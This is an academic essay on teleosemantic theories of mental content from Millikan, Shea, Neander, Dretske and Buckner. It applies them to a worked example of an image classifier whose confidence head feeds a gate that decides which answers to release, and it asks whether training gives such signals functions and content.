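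The requirement that producer and consumer cooperate also affects when the second content appears. The engineers trained the head before the labeller existed, so success in choosing photographs to label was not yet a reason to keep the head. At first the labeller merely exploits a signal meant for the gate, much as a predator might exploit the mating call of its prey. Low acquires its second content only when the labeller's successes become part of the reason the engineers keep the head.

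It is also not always obvious how many consumers there are. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga names multiple connections as one of the features of cognitive systems that are hard to fit into the simple producer-consumer scheme. Artiga also discusses the worry that nothing settles whether the consumer is one mechanism, another, or both together. He replies that scientists already investigate such questions, for instance when they ask which brain area passes signals to which in recognising faces. In the worked system, the engineers can remove the labeller without touching the gate, which is a good reason to count them as two consumers. If the engineers always kept or discarded both together because of their combined benefit, it would be more natural to count them as one consumer that needs a more complicated condition to hold.

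### Does the signal also have to carry information?

Millikan's definition does not require a signal to correlate with what it represents. Shea argued in 2007 that this omission prevents her theory from explaining success, and his own later theory gives correlation a larger role. Peter Godfrey-Smith had sketched the same objection in 1996.

People often explain success by citing a true belief. In Artiga's example, John gets a beer from the fridge because he correctly believes there is one inside. But if a belief's content is defined as the condition under which acting on it succeeds, then explaining John's success by the truth of his belief seems to amount to saying that he succeeded because the condition for success held. Shea compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that a drug makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea grants that citing John's true belief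 excludes luck and outside help, but thinks it does little more than place his success in a familiar pattern.

Shea's remedy was to add an input condition. A signal R represents C only if R also carries information about C, meaning that C is more likely when R occurs than when it does not, for some common natural reason within a certain region and period. R's having carried this information must also help explain why the system exists. High easily meets the statistical part of the condition for correctness, familiarity and a large margin, since each is more likely given High than given Low.

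Adding the condition would therefore not change what High represents. The gate's needs would still have to select correctness from the three. The dispute is whether this content can explain the gate's success.

Millikan replied that the truth of a representation can explain success without reference to natural information. Her account still includes information, because simple representational systems depend on signs that are reliable in their own surroundings. She calls what these signs carry "locally recurrent natural information" and argues that it fills this role better than Shea's correlations. But it helps explain how the producer works, rather than why true representations lead to success.

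Artiga defends the standard theory mainly by arguing that content, in Millikan's sense, depends only on past successes. A dormitive virtue, by contrast, is a disposition to cause sleep now, so it can't explain much about why someone is falling asleep. Biologists similarly distinguish an adaptation from a trait that is currently adaptive. Elephants' tusks are an adaptation, although they now attract poachers. If High got its content from the training photographs, that content does not presuppose success on a new photograph and can help to explain it. Artiga adds that a content implies much more than success, including a producer and a consumer whose functions developed together. And when a bee's dance has a content that no earlier dance had, it can't simply be repeating a past pattern.

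The appeal to the past removes the strict circularity, but the explanation can still leave out a lot. The truth of High explains why the gate gained a point on a particular photograph when it might have lost four, but not why 630 of the 700 released answers were right. To explain that, we need the correlation between High and correct answers, which Shea's condition supplies. Artiga objects that true and false signals carry the same correlational information, so that information cannot explain why one succeeds and another fails. He is right about any single photograph, but the correlation can still explain the overall rate of success. Millikan could accept that explanation and still deny that the correlation is part of what gives High its content.

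Signals that occur only once are harder for the input condition to handle. Suppose a bee performs a particular dance for the first time and there is no food at the place it indicates. That dance has never correlated with food there, so by Shea's condition it seems to have no content and therefore cannot be false. A head that outputs 0.8731 only once, for a wrong answer, presents the same difficulty. Shea could reply by applying the condition to the scale as a whole, since scores close to 0.8731 may correlate with correct answers even if that exact score never recurs.

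## Shea: what explains why the behaviour was kept

Shea's 2007 proposal added an input condition to a theory that otherwise resembled Millikan's. In his 2018 book, Shea still ties content to functions but no longer gives the consumer a special role. He asks how a whole system does what selection, learning or a designer has kept it doing. Part of the answer is that its internal states correlate with the world, and the correlations that most directly explain its performance determine what those states represent.

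### Task functions

Shea begins with behaviour that looks goal-directed. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, slips, recovers and gets past the guard on the pole, and anyone watching can see that it is after the nuts. Getting the nuts is a robust outcome. A system S produces an outcome F robustly if and only if

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and
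2. S produces F in a range of different external conditions that could affect whether it succeeds.

A ball that shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points. Shea does not count this as robust in his sense, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever its surroundings.

A system could robustly do something useless, so robustness alone does not separate success from failure. Shea therefore adds stabilisation. An outcome is stabilised when its past effects help to explain why the system still produces it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback or, in an organism, because the outcome helps the individual to stay alive. When a monkey reaches for a grape, it moves its arm and gets the grape, but only getting the grape directly explains why the habit lasts.

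A task function is an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. Deliberate design can replace stabilisation, but not robustness. Shea adds that a designed function depends on the designer's thoughts, so it cannot be the ultimate source of content.

Shea illustrates the theory with an invented machine that moves along a line. One internal quantity varies with the machine's position, and another sets a target position. The difference between them drives the wheels. The target changes at random until the machine happens to reach a power source and recharge, and then it stays fixed. From then on, the machine returns to the power source from wherever it starts, and it succeeds because the first quantity correctly represents its position. If noise disturbs that quantity, the machine stops in the wrong place, and misrepresentation explains the failure.

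In the worked system, the equivalent outcome is releasing right answers and withholding wrong ones. As before, suppose the engineers kept the head and the gate because together they raised the score on the training photographs.

### Unmediated explanation

A system can exploit a correlation only if it is dependable. As in 2007, Shea requires the correlation to hold throughout some region for a single underlying reason. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat indicates harmful bacteria, and the same shade in leaves happens to indicate a plant toxin. Someone who learned from meat to avoid that shade would be right about the leaves only by accident.

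Many correlations pass this test, so Shea selects among them by their role in explaining how the system's internal processing performs its task functions. A state R represents a condition C if R's correlation with C plays an unmediated role, meaning that the explanation does not also have to cite a correlation between C and some further condition.

Philosophers often test theories of content on the frog, which darts out its tongue when a cell in its eye responds to a small black thing passing by. The cell's correlation with small black things helps to explain how frogs survive, but only given that most small black things in the area are flies. Its correlation with flies helps to explain survival without that further fact, because flies feed the frog whatever their colour.

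In a 2020 reply to critics, Shea applied the same reasoning to a rat in a maze. From location L, the rat sees food elsewhere and takes an efficient route to it. A cell in the rat's brain fires whenever the rat is at L. Its firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor and with a particular arrangement of visible features. The route leads to the food because the rat is at L, and the dot explains the rat's success only if we add that the dot marks L. The rat might even recognise L by the dot, but Shea stresses that the test concerns what made the behaviour succeed, not how the cell came to correlate with the location.

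Familiarity, like the dot, explains the gate's 350 points only if we add that the classifier is usually right about familiar photographs. (It was right about between 595 and 630 of the 665 familiar photographs that scored High.) Correctness explains the points without this addition, because correct answers earn them.

The same requirement excludes some of the odder candidates. High correlates perfectly with membership in the set of photographs that produce High, but Shea considers such contrived conditions poorly suited to causal explanations. "Releasing this answer will earn a point" fails because it restates the success it is supposed to explain. Shea rejects "something that will promote fitness" as the content of the frog's signal for the same reason.

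He also offers a fallible test, which is to imagine one correlation becoming stronger or weaker and see how much the system's performance changes. Suppose the head still outputs High 700 times, but one of the candidate conditions now holds every time. If that condition is familiarity or the margin, suppose also that the answers are right as often as they were among the original Highs that met it.

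| Condition that always accompanies High | Right answers released | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is correct | 700 | 700 |
| The input is familiar | 626 to 663 | 332 to 516 |
| The margin is large | 629 to 639 | 345 to 396 |

The results are ranges because the original figures leave open how far the conditions overlap. A perfect correlation with correctness would double the score of 350. A perfect correlation with familiarity or the margin would raise it by much less, or might lower it slightly. Correctness ranks first although High occurs with it less often than with familiarity or the margin.

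### The same signal in a new setting

Suppose the engineers move the system to a place where most photographs show one of two very similar-looking classes. The training set included a few such photographs, so the new ones are familiar. The head outputs High in 100 cases, and 60 of those answers are correct. The gate releases all 100 and scores 60 − (4 × 40) = −100 points. At the training rate, 90 of the answers would have been correct and the gate would have scored 90 − (4 × 10) = +50.

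If High means that the answer is correct, it was false 40 times, 30 more than the engineers would have expected from the training record. Each extra error turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 4, so the 30 errors account for the whole 150-point shortfall. If High means that the input is familiar, it was true all 100 times, and there were no errors to explain the shortfall.

The loss does not refute the familiarity reading, which can explain it by the classifier no longer doing well on familiar photographs. Shea's theory allows a system to represent everything correctly and still fail because of its surroundings. But on the familiarity reading, High was true of both the 60 answers that gained a point and the 40 that lost four, so its truth cannot explain the difference between them. Of the two readings, only correctness lets true representations explain the successes and false ones the failures,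 as Shea thinks content should.

The weaker correlation in the new setting does not change what High represents. On Shea's theory, what High represents depends on the conditions in which the engineers decided to keep the system, and in those conditions High accompanied a correct answer nine times in ten.

### Whether the gate is robust enough

All this assumes that the system has a task function, and the gate alone is a poor candidate because it only compares one number with a threshold. Shea describes a plant that closes its flowers at night in response to falling temperature. Natural selection may have favoured closing at night, but this is not a task function, because the plant responds to only one kind of input. A plant that also responds to fading light has two ways of detecting the evening, and Shea grants it a very simple task function. Slight variations in one input do not count as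 different kinds, so a mechanism that responds to both 20°C and 19.5°C still has only one kind of input.

Shea gives the related example of a rifle's firing pin, which moves when the trigger moves, and then the bullet leaves the barrel. Calling the pin's movement a representation of the user's finger would only relabel the steps of the mechanical explanation. By this standard, a gate that opens at 0.9 looks much like a firing pin.

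Task functions belong to whole systems, however, and this one includes the classifier and the head. The classifier can recognise a cat from many angles, and the head can output High for right answers about cats, lorries and teapots. These cases have little in common as patterns of pixels, but they share a relation between the answer and the thing photographed. Shea calls this "bridging", and he thinks content belongs in explanations because it captures such patterns. He also assigns a task function to ALCOVE, a small neural network that he imagines being trained to sort objects into two boxes by features such as size and brightness.

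The whole system therefore has a reasonable claim to a task function, but the strength of the claim depends on the head. A head that relied only on the margin would be closer to the plant that senses only temperature, while one that combined several cues, each able to make up for another's failure, would be closer to the plant that also senses light. The range of conditions in which the system succeeds also matters, and the new setting shows that it may be narrow. Shea holds that robustness comes in degrees and that content generally explains more in more robust systems. So on his theory, High may represent correctness, but that content may not explain very much.

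Millikan has no robustness condition, so her theory and Shea's disagree about some simple cases. She thinks the magnets in her bacteria represent the direction of low-oxygen water. Shea denies that they represent anything, because swimming towards that water is a stabilised outcome but not a robust one. He also doubts that the bacteria have enough internal structure to carry out an algorithm, and notes that even dead ones line up with a magnetic field.

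### Earlier stages and second uses

Most systems compute their final signal from earlier ones, which may have contents of their own. In one of Shea's examples, part of the visual system responds to the colours of surfaces and another part to movement in small patches of the scene. A later state combines their outputs and correlates with the direction a whole object is moving. That correlation explains why an animal succeeds in reaching for the object, so the later state represents direction. The earlier states represent colour and local movement because their correlations with these explain how the later state comes to correlate with direction.

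Each unit in ALCOVE's middle layer responds to a particular object, but its activity also correlates with the object's category. The test of strengthening correlations can't determine whether the unit represents the object or the category, because confusing two objects of the same category does no harm. Shea concludes that it represents the object. The network first detects features, then recognises the object and then sorts it, and an account that said the last two stages both represent the category would leave out the step of recognising the object.

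Suppose the head in the worked system combines a component that tracks familiarity with one that tracks the margin. By the same reasoning, the first component could represent that the input is familiar, because this would help explain how High comes to accompany right answers. High would still represent that the answer is correct. Whether a real head has such components is an empirical question. The head that Alves and Vermeersch trained weighs 2,304 numbers, and perhaps none of them has such a simple role.

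A single signal can also serve two purposes. When a chicken sees a predator, it makes a call that lets other chickens escape and shows the predator that it has lost the advantage of surprise. Similarly, the command to raise an arm goes both to the arm muscles and to the muscles that keep the body balanced, which adjust before any sensation of movement arrives. The command has a directive content for the arm muscles, "go up", and also a descriptive content for the balancing muscles, that the arm is about to be up.

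On Shea's theory, a signal has directive content if it brings about a condition and doing so helps explain the system's performance. It has descriptive content if the performance is explained partly by a condition holding when the signal occurs, whether or not the signal brought that condition about. High has both kinds of content, as it did on Millikan's theory, because it causes the answer to be released but doesn't cause the answer to be correct.

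Shea's account does not rely on consumers, so he does not need to decide how many a system contains. For the labeller that treats Low as a sign of an unfamiliar photograph, he would ask whether improving the training set is one of the system's task functions and, if so, which correlation explains how the system performs it.

### Probability as content or as manner

So far High has been simply true or false, but it is also the number 0.9. Shea allows an internal state to represent a probability distribution if the distribution that accompanies the state helps to explain the system's success. Such a content can be more or less accurate. One measure of its inaccuracy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra information in bits that it takes, on average, to describe what happens if one assumes the represented probabilities instead of the actual ones. On the training photographs High's divergence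 is zero, because 90 per cent of the answers were correct. In the new setting it is

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.45 bits.

The philosopher Steven Gross, in a review that Shea answered in 2020, asked whether the probability is part of what is represented or part of how it is represented. High might represent that there is a 0.9 chance that the answer is correct, or it might represent only that the answer is correct, with a strength of 0.9, much as someone can be fairly sure that it will rain without thinking about probability. With people, we can ask whether they are using the concept of probability, but a confidence head has no concepts, so it is harder to tell the two apart.

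Shea tentatively proposes a test for whether a probability belongs to the content of a representation or to the manner of representation. Suppose a visual state has accompanied objects moving at 100 degrees per second on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and an animal has learned to act on it. The surroundings then change, so that the average is 95 and the standard deviation 15, and some of the animal's actions fail. The probability belongs to the content if the distance between the represented and actual distributions explains how often the actions fail, or by how much, and to the manner otherwise.

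For a gate with one threshold, the test counts against putting 0.9 in the content. The gate lost points because fewer than 80 per cent of the answers were right, however far the head's number was from the truth. If the head had output 0.99 in the same 100 cases, its output would have been further from the truth, but the gate would have released the same answers and scored the same −100. The worked system seems to pass the test because the gap between the represented probability of 0.9 and the actual one of 0.6 accounts for exactly the missing 150 points. Each difference of 0.1 is worth half a point per answer, so a gap of 0.3 is worth 150 points over 100 answers. But the gate has no expectations, so those points are a shortfall only from what the engineers expected.

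A gate that also receives a varying penalty gives the opposite result. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). A signal of 0.9 makes this gate answer at any penalty below 9, but at the actual rate of 0.6 it should answer only below 1.5, so it chooses wrongly at every penalty between 1.5 and 9. With a signal of 0.7, it would choose wrongly only between 1.5 and about 2.3. The size of the mismatch explains how often this gate fails, so by Shea's test its signal has a probabilistic content.

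The simpler gate's signal may not have a probabilistic manner. Shea points out that a state can carry statistical information that makes no difference to later processing, and such information belongs to neither content nor manner. For a gate with one threshold, the difference between 0.9 and 0.99 is information of this kind. He also takes seriously the possibility that systems without concepts have no definite distinction between content and manner.

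### Egan's objection

Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea's choice among correlations reflects what theorists want from an explanation. Flies, small dark things and nutritious flying objects all make the frog's cell fire, and all three causal relations are objective. Once we describe the frog's task as getting nutrients, an explanation that cites nutritious objects is simpler and clearer than one that cites dark things. But Egan sees no difference in the world that makes only one of these relations "unmediated". If our preference for clear explanations is all that selects the content, Shea has not shown that content is an objective feature of the frog.

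Shea replies that "unmediated" describes the causes of stabilisation. A fly's nutrients help a frog survive and the fly's colour does not, no matter who is explaining it. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but the mass tips the scales. Citing the real cause usually makes an explanation clearer, but the clarity does not make it the cause. He compares this to the length of a text, which depends on the number of words even though longer texts tend to be harder to explain.

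This reply works well for the gate, because its score depends on correctness no matter who is explaining it. Interests also matter in another way, because the engineers chose the scoring rule. If they had awarded points for answering on familiar photographs, High might have represented familiarity. The content therefore depends on the engineers' purposes, but Egan's charge is about the preferences of those who explain the system.

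Egan also argues that explanations can do without content. On her view, the internal structures and their correlations with distant things are real, but calling the structures representations is a convenient gloss. For example, the loss of 100 points follows from the gate's wiring, the scoring rule and the proportion of right answers in the new setting, all of which can be described without mentioning content.

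Shea answers that correlations can explain how a system produces an outcome, but that explaining why the outcome counts as a success also requires the history of stabilisation. Shea thinks the remaining dispute is only about a label if someone accepts robustness, stabilisation and internal correlations together and objects only to the word "representation". Egan disagrees, because she thinks this combination explains success and failure without any appeal to content.

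Egan's position in this second argument is stronger for a system as simple as the gate. The scoring rule already determines what counts as success, and engineers can describe every step from the photograph to the score. Saying that 40 Highs were false summarises part of that description. By Shea's own account, content should add more when many different inputs and actions lead to the same outcome. But the summary can still be right or wrong. Someone who reported that none of the 100 Highs was false, because every photograph was familiar, would have missed what went wrong.

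### Whether history and mechanism fit together

Shea's theory combines facts about a system's past with facts about how it works now. Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that the two parts do not complement each other as the theory requires. On a weak reading of robustness, for instance, everything that natural selection favours is robust, so robustness adds nothing to stabilisation. On a strong reading, a system needs at least two ways of detecting the relevant condition to be robust, like a plant that senses both temperature and light. We can establish that by examining the mechanism, so Sánchez concludes that the system's history adds nothing.

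According to Sánchez, Shea responds that robustness and stabilisation are distinct but tend to occur together for natural reasons, and that robustness is a matter of degree. Sánchez objects that a theory meant to exclude some systems has to distinguish robust systems from those that are not.

The conclusion about the strong reading goes too far. If someone wired the gate backwards, it would release answers on Low and withhold them on High. The system would have the same classifier and head and be just as sensitive to its inputs, but 180 of the 300 answers it released on the training photographs would be wrong. This would be a failure because the engineers kept the original arrangement for its right answers, a fact that examining the mechanism wouldn't reveal. (Shea makes a similar point using imaginary creatures with no past.) The objection about degrees is harder to answer, since a gate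 fed by a simple head is the kind of borderline case that a sharper criterion would settle.

Sánchez raises a parallel problem about content. One of Shea's examples is a monkey that learns to choose the larger of two collections of objects, using an internal quantity that varies with their number. If its task function is to choose the more numerous collection, number is already part of the task, and the correlation seems to play no further role in determining what the internal quantity represents.

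This is a fair description of High. The task is to release correct answers, so correctness comes from the task, and the correlation shows only that High can represent it. The correlation matters more at the earlier stages. The task isn't defined in terms of familiarity, so if a component inside the head represents familiarity, its correlation with familiar inputs must be part of the reason.

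## Whether training gives a signal a function

In the account so far, High gets its content from the engineers' decision to keep the head and the gate because the two earned points. But the engineers had to train the head before it could earn points, and training also keeps some arrangements and changes others. Training might therefore give the head's output a function, and perhaps a content, before any gate uses it.

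### Three meanings of "training target"

"Training target" can refer to a label, a process or a purpose. The label is the value that training compares with the head's output, here 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 for one marked wrong. The comparison gives a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The process is the rule that changes the weights, usually gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The purpose is what the engineers want the head to do, such as keep wrong answers away from customers.

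Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a bank that trains a program to predict which loans will default. The programmer then notices that some mistakes cost more than others, and changes the feedback from "right" or "wrong" to the amount of money that each mistake loses. The retrained program may make more mistakes about defaults and still save the bank money. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it has turned from a detector of defaults into a detector of costly defaults, in which case the extra "mistakes" are not mistakes. Only the feedback needed to change, because the bank presumably wanted to make money all along and the rule for changing the weights could have stayed the same.

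### What squared error rewards

One common loss is the squared difference between output and label. Take a group of answers that look the same to the head, so that it gives them all the same output c, and suppose that a proportion p of them are correct. Each correct answer adds (1 − c)² to the loss and each wrong one adds c², so the average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(c − p), which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the loss is lowest when c equals p. The best output is therefore the probability that the answer is correct, given the evidence the head can use. In the worked system, that is 0.9 for the 700 Highs and 0.4 for the 300 Lows, which the head already outputs.

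The average loss can also be written as p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The second term is the loss added by misjudging the probability, and it is zero when c = p. The first term depends on how well the head's evidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A head with no evidence would minimize its average loss by always outputting 0.75, which gives 0.1875. The average loss for the head in the worked example is 0.135.

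This seems to favour correctness as the content of the output, but heads that respond to different things can have the same loss. Suppose the margin and familiarity are equally good guides to correctness in another set of 1,000 photographs. A head that responds only to the margin can then have the same loss as one that responds only to familiarity.

| Margin | Input | Photographs | Correct answers | Margin head | Familiarity head |
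| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Familiar | 600 | 560 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Large | Unfamiliar | 100 | 70 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Small | Familiar | 100 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Small | Unfamiliar | 200 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each head outputs 0.9 for 700 photographs, of which the classifier gets 630 right, and 0.4 for 300, of which it gets 120 right. Each has a loss of 0.135, and each would earn the gate 350 points. Yet they disagree about 200 photographs, and behind a fogged lens the margin head might go on outputting 0.9 while the familiarity head dropped to 0.4. The labels determine the best output for a given body of evidence, but not which evidence the head uses. (A head that read both cues would have a loss of about 0.117, so training would tend to combine them if it could.)

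Cappelen and Dever think cases like this matter for content. They point out that two networks trained on the same data can sort new cases differently, which suggests that the networks were detecting different properties. They also imagine a bank that asks a financial adviser to approve loans that will improve its finances. If someone asks the adviser what he looks for and he says "loans that will improve the bank's finances", he is evading the question. He looks for some other property, and the bank's finances are the reason he looks for it. By the same reasoning, the margin head detects large margins, and correctness is only the reason it does so.

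This describes the adviser's method well, but not what his verdicts are about. If he approves a loan that has the property he looks for and it ruins the bank, his advice was wrong even though he followed his method. So the equal losses show that the labels do not determine which cue a head uses, but not that the head's output is about that cue.

### Training by label and training by result

Engineers could also train a head without labels, using only the points that the gate earns under its scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 0.85 chance of being right. Releasing it earns 0.25 points on average, whether the head's output was 0.85 or 0.99. If the head were trained on labels with squared error, an output of 0.99 would have an expected loss about 0.02 higher than an output of 0.85. Training on points therefore rewards the head only for putting each answer on the right side of the threshold,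 whereas training on labels rewards it for getting the whole scale right. Points also provide less information than labels, because the gate scores 0 for withholding an answer whether or not the answer was right.

Theories of content disagree about which of these histories matters more. The philosopher Karen Neander developed a producer-based version of teleosemantics, on which a signal's content depends on the mechanism that makes it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises her view as the claim that a perceptual state gets its content from its function of being reliably produced by some feature of the environment. For example, certain states in a toad's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favoured toads with these states because those toads caught more flies, but on Neander's view the states represent small, dark, moving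 things, not flies.

Training by label suits this theory because it shapes the producer directly and needs no consumer. But the theory may not give High the content that the labels suggest, because a large margin, rather than correctness, causes the head to output High. If we treat the heads like the toad, the margin head's output represents a large margin and the familiarity head's represents a familiar input. This distinguishes two heads that have the same loss. The drawback is that when a wrong answer has a large margin, the margin head's High would be true, even though training penalised the head for producing it.

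Dretske's later theory, which he published in 1988, starts from what learning connects a state to. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its conditions:

1. an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment,
2. the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

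Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds that they taste good and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Learning has recruited the state to control pecking because the state indicates red pellets, and so the state comes to represent them.

Training through the gate's points resembles the bird's learning because it connects a state of the network to an act, releasing the answer. But the state it recruits is the internal activity that the head reads, rather than High. High would be a recruited indicator only if learning also shaped what High leads to, for instance by setting the gate's threshold.

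Buckner (2021) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske faces a dilemma. If a state must correlate perfectly with what it represents, the problem of errors during learning returns. If a weaker correlation is enough, many features qualify. A state that guides a bird's pecking may indicate houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks to different degrees, and each of these correlates with the reward to some extent. The second problem is less serious for the gate, because it earns points for right answers, not for large margins or familiar inputs. If learning recruits a state because of what earns points, correctness is the best candidate for what the state has the function of indicating.

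### Whether gradient descent selects

Both theories assume that learning can give a state a function. Butlin argues that training a neural network can do this because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't, much as natural selection preserves useful traits. He concedes that a thing doesn't always have a function just because one of its effects makes it persist. If gas escaping from a hose poisons everyone who comes to mend it, the leak will last, but poisoning people is not its function. Learning more plausibly gives rise to functions because, like natural selection, it can build up complex systems that achieve their outcomes robustly. Learning processes also have functions of their own, which come from natural selection or from the people who design them.

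Goldstein and Levinstein also treat training as a form of selection, with loss in place of fitness. They note that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They consider this difference irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Training by gradient descent may not give a signal a function. A function is supposed to be an effect that explains why something is there. Gradient descent calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss and then makes that change, rather than trying out variants and keeping the ones that do best. A new weight is therefore in place before it has had any effects, and its presence seems to be explained by a calculation about effects rather than by effects it has actually had.

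A better defence appeals to how training converges. For a single answer, the slope of the squared error is twice the gap between the output and the label. At an output of 0.9, each correct answer pushes the output up with a strength of 0.2 and each wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 1.8, so nine correct answers balance one wrong one. If the output were 0.95 for the same answers, the total downward push would exceed the upward push and the weights would change. Weights persist when their outputs match the proportion of correct answers, so their actual effects explain why they persist. The defence is weaker if the engineers stop training early, since some weights may then have survived only because training ended before it changed them.

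A system can have a function in this sense without having a goal. According to Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and rewards, as when a game-playing program learns to make a move that brings a reward several moves later. An image classifier's outputs have no such effects in training, and the gate's don't either if each photograph arrives independently of what the gate did with the last one. Even a head trained on points would then have a function but no goal. The lack of a goal doesn't rule out content on the theories of Millikan, Shea or Neander, which require only functions.

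### A function to do what?

If training confers a function, it might be to match the labels or to track the truth. The two differ whenever a label is wrong. Suppose the marking program always rejects right answers that use an unexpected synonym. The head will learn to give those answers low scores, and the weights that do so will persist because the scores match the labels. The engineers would call this a fault in the labels, but nothing in training makes it one. To say that the head should have scored those answers highly, we have to appeal to the engineers' purpose or to what a gate needs.

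In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a state needs two relations to the world to have content of its own. It must carry information about something through a causal connection, and a history of selection or learning must give it a function, so that it can be wrong. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports their view that language models trained only to predict the next word seem to lack functions that involve the world. Further training that makes a model more likely to produce statements labelled as true may supply such functions, because it requires the model's output to match how things are.

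On this view, there is a good case that a confidence head has the function of representing whether answers are right, since its labels record this, however imperfectly. The case is weaker for a language model's word probabilities, because training rewarded them for matching what people write, and a popular mistake can be very probable text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. A model that represents some physics will predict a physics textbook better, so training on prediction may select for tracking physical facts. This is plausible for states deep inside the network, but it gives less reason to think that the output probabilities have that function.

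Cappelen and Dever list three places where an AI system's purpose might come from: its designers' intentions, some equivalent of its own survival, or the combination of people and machine. These give different results for the head in the synonym example. Its weights survived by matching the labels, while the designers and the combined system both need the truth. Cappelen and Dever do not choose between the three, but suggest asking which would give the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. That may be sensible advice for interpreters, but it makes the function depend on them, which Millikan and Shea set out to avoid.

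### A gate added to frozen weights

Suppose engineers train a head on labels, freeze its weights and connect a gate a month later. The gate did not influence the weights. Freezing the weights need not remove the functions that the head gained in training. Butlin argues that a game-playing system still counts as an agent after it stops learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. By the same reasoning, a frozen head can keep its function of matching labels.

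Whether the output has any content during the month without a gate depends on the theory. On a producer-based theory it can, because the head already has the function of responding in a certain way. Millikan's theory requires a consumer, and so far only the loss calculation has used the output, which adjusts the head but does nothing with the answer. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states within a system that already has an organised use for them, and was not designed to explain how that organisation arises. In this case the organisation is incomplete, because the head exists but nothing yet reads its output.

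On Shea's theory, the system can have a function as soon as the gate is added, because deliberate design counts as a source of functions. Dretske's theory gives less support for a function, since the engineers wired High to the gate by hand and the connection wasn't learned. On Millikan's theory, the gate's successes must become a reason for keeping it, which can happen quickly. Suppose the engineers try thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 on the worked system's original 1,000 photographs. The gate scores −250 at 0.3, where it releases every answer, 350 at 0.5, and 0 at 0.95, where it releases none. If the engineers keep 0.5, they have selected an arrangement by its effects without changing the weights. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a few examples in a prompt may immediately give a language model a new function.

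The case is harder when training and use disagree. Suppose the labels recorded whether each photograph was familiar, and the engineers then used the head to decide which answers to release. Shea describes a similar conflict in which someone uses a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark. The glow has one function from evolution and another from design. If the gate releases a wrong answer about a familiar photograph, the head has done what it learned to do, but the gate has failed. An engineer needs to know both facts to fix the problem, so there is little to gain from insisting that only one of these histories gives the output its function. The labels don't settle what counts as success for the gate, however, because it works only if the answers it releases are correct, whatever the head learned to report.

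### Identical weights with no history

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a freak event in a swamp produced an exact physical duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" would behave just like the person but would have no evolutionary or personal past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the case to isolate the question of whether content in AI systems needs the right historical origin or can also come from learning, design, stabilisation and a state's role in the system.

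A random number generator could, by an enormous coincidence, produce a head whose weights all match those of a trained head. Engineers who copy a trained head do so because the original worked, and the copy inherits its functions much as a chick's heart inherits the function of its parents' hearts. But no label or score shaped the weights of the randomly generated head, even though a gate attached to it would earn the same 350 points.

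On a strictly historical theory, the twin's output has no function and so no content. Cappelen and Dever call the corresponding verdict about Swampman arguably bad. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, and gives a more realistic example of two systems that behave alike but have different histories. One network learns to play a game from rewards, and the other learns from labels to imitate everything the first one does. In Butlin's view, only the first is an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the later effects of its moves.

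Shea defends the historical verdict with two swamp monkeys, creatures that have no evolutionary history. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. When they are first created, he argues, nothing makes one of them successful and the other a failure. A difference emerges as they interact with the world, because grasping grapes feeds the first monkey and reinforces its habit, while the second monkey's habit gets it no food and is not reinforced. Shea finds this easier to accept than the standard theory's verdict that such creatures would have no contents even after a lifetime of learning.

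We can run the same comparison with two random heads, one identical to the trained head and the other with High and Low swapped. Before anyone uses them, neither is malfunctioning. When the engineers test them, the first scores 350, and the second scores −600 because it releases the answers that the first would withhold. The engineers keep the first, which has a function from then on. Unlike a monkey, a frozen head cannot gain a function unaided, because it cannot learn and because Shea counts a thing's contribution to its own survival as a source of function only if the thing is an organism.

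The twins perform equally well, so their histories don't matter for predicting performance. Cappelen and Dever discuss the proposal to treat a detector's output simply as evidence, without giving it content. They object that success on the training cases gives little reason to trust the detector on new ones, since tiny changes to an image can make a classifier fail. But that worry applies equally to both twins, because they have the same weights. History does help determine whether a change counts as a malfunction. If damage to a weight makes the trained head start outputting High for wrong answers, the head has malfunctioned, whereas an untested twin with the same damage has only become a different device.

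### Looking forward instead of back

Buckner avoids relying on the past. On his theory, a representation is about whatever property it would come to indicate better if properly functioning error-correcting learning revised it. Suppose an animal's duck-representation becomes active when the animal sees a plastic decoy. The animal has learned to expect feathers and quacking, and when the decoy does not quack, it gives more weight to quacking in future. It does not need to know in advance what a duck is, because each correction uses only its present expectations and what it then perceives. If such corrections would reliably make the representation a better indicator of ducks, it is already about ducks, even while decoys often trigger it.

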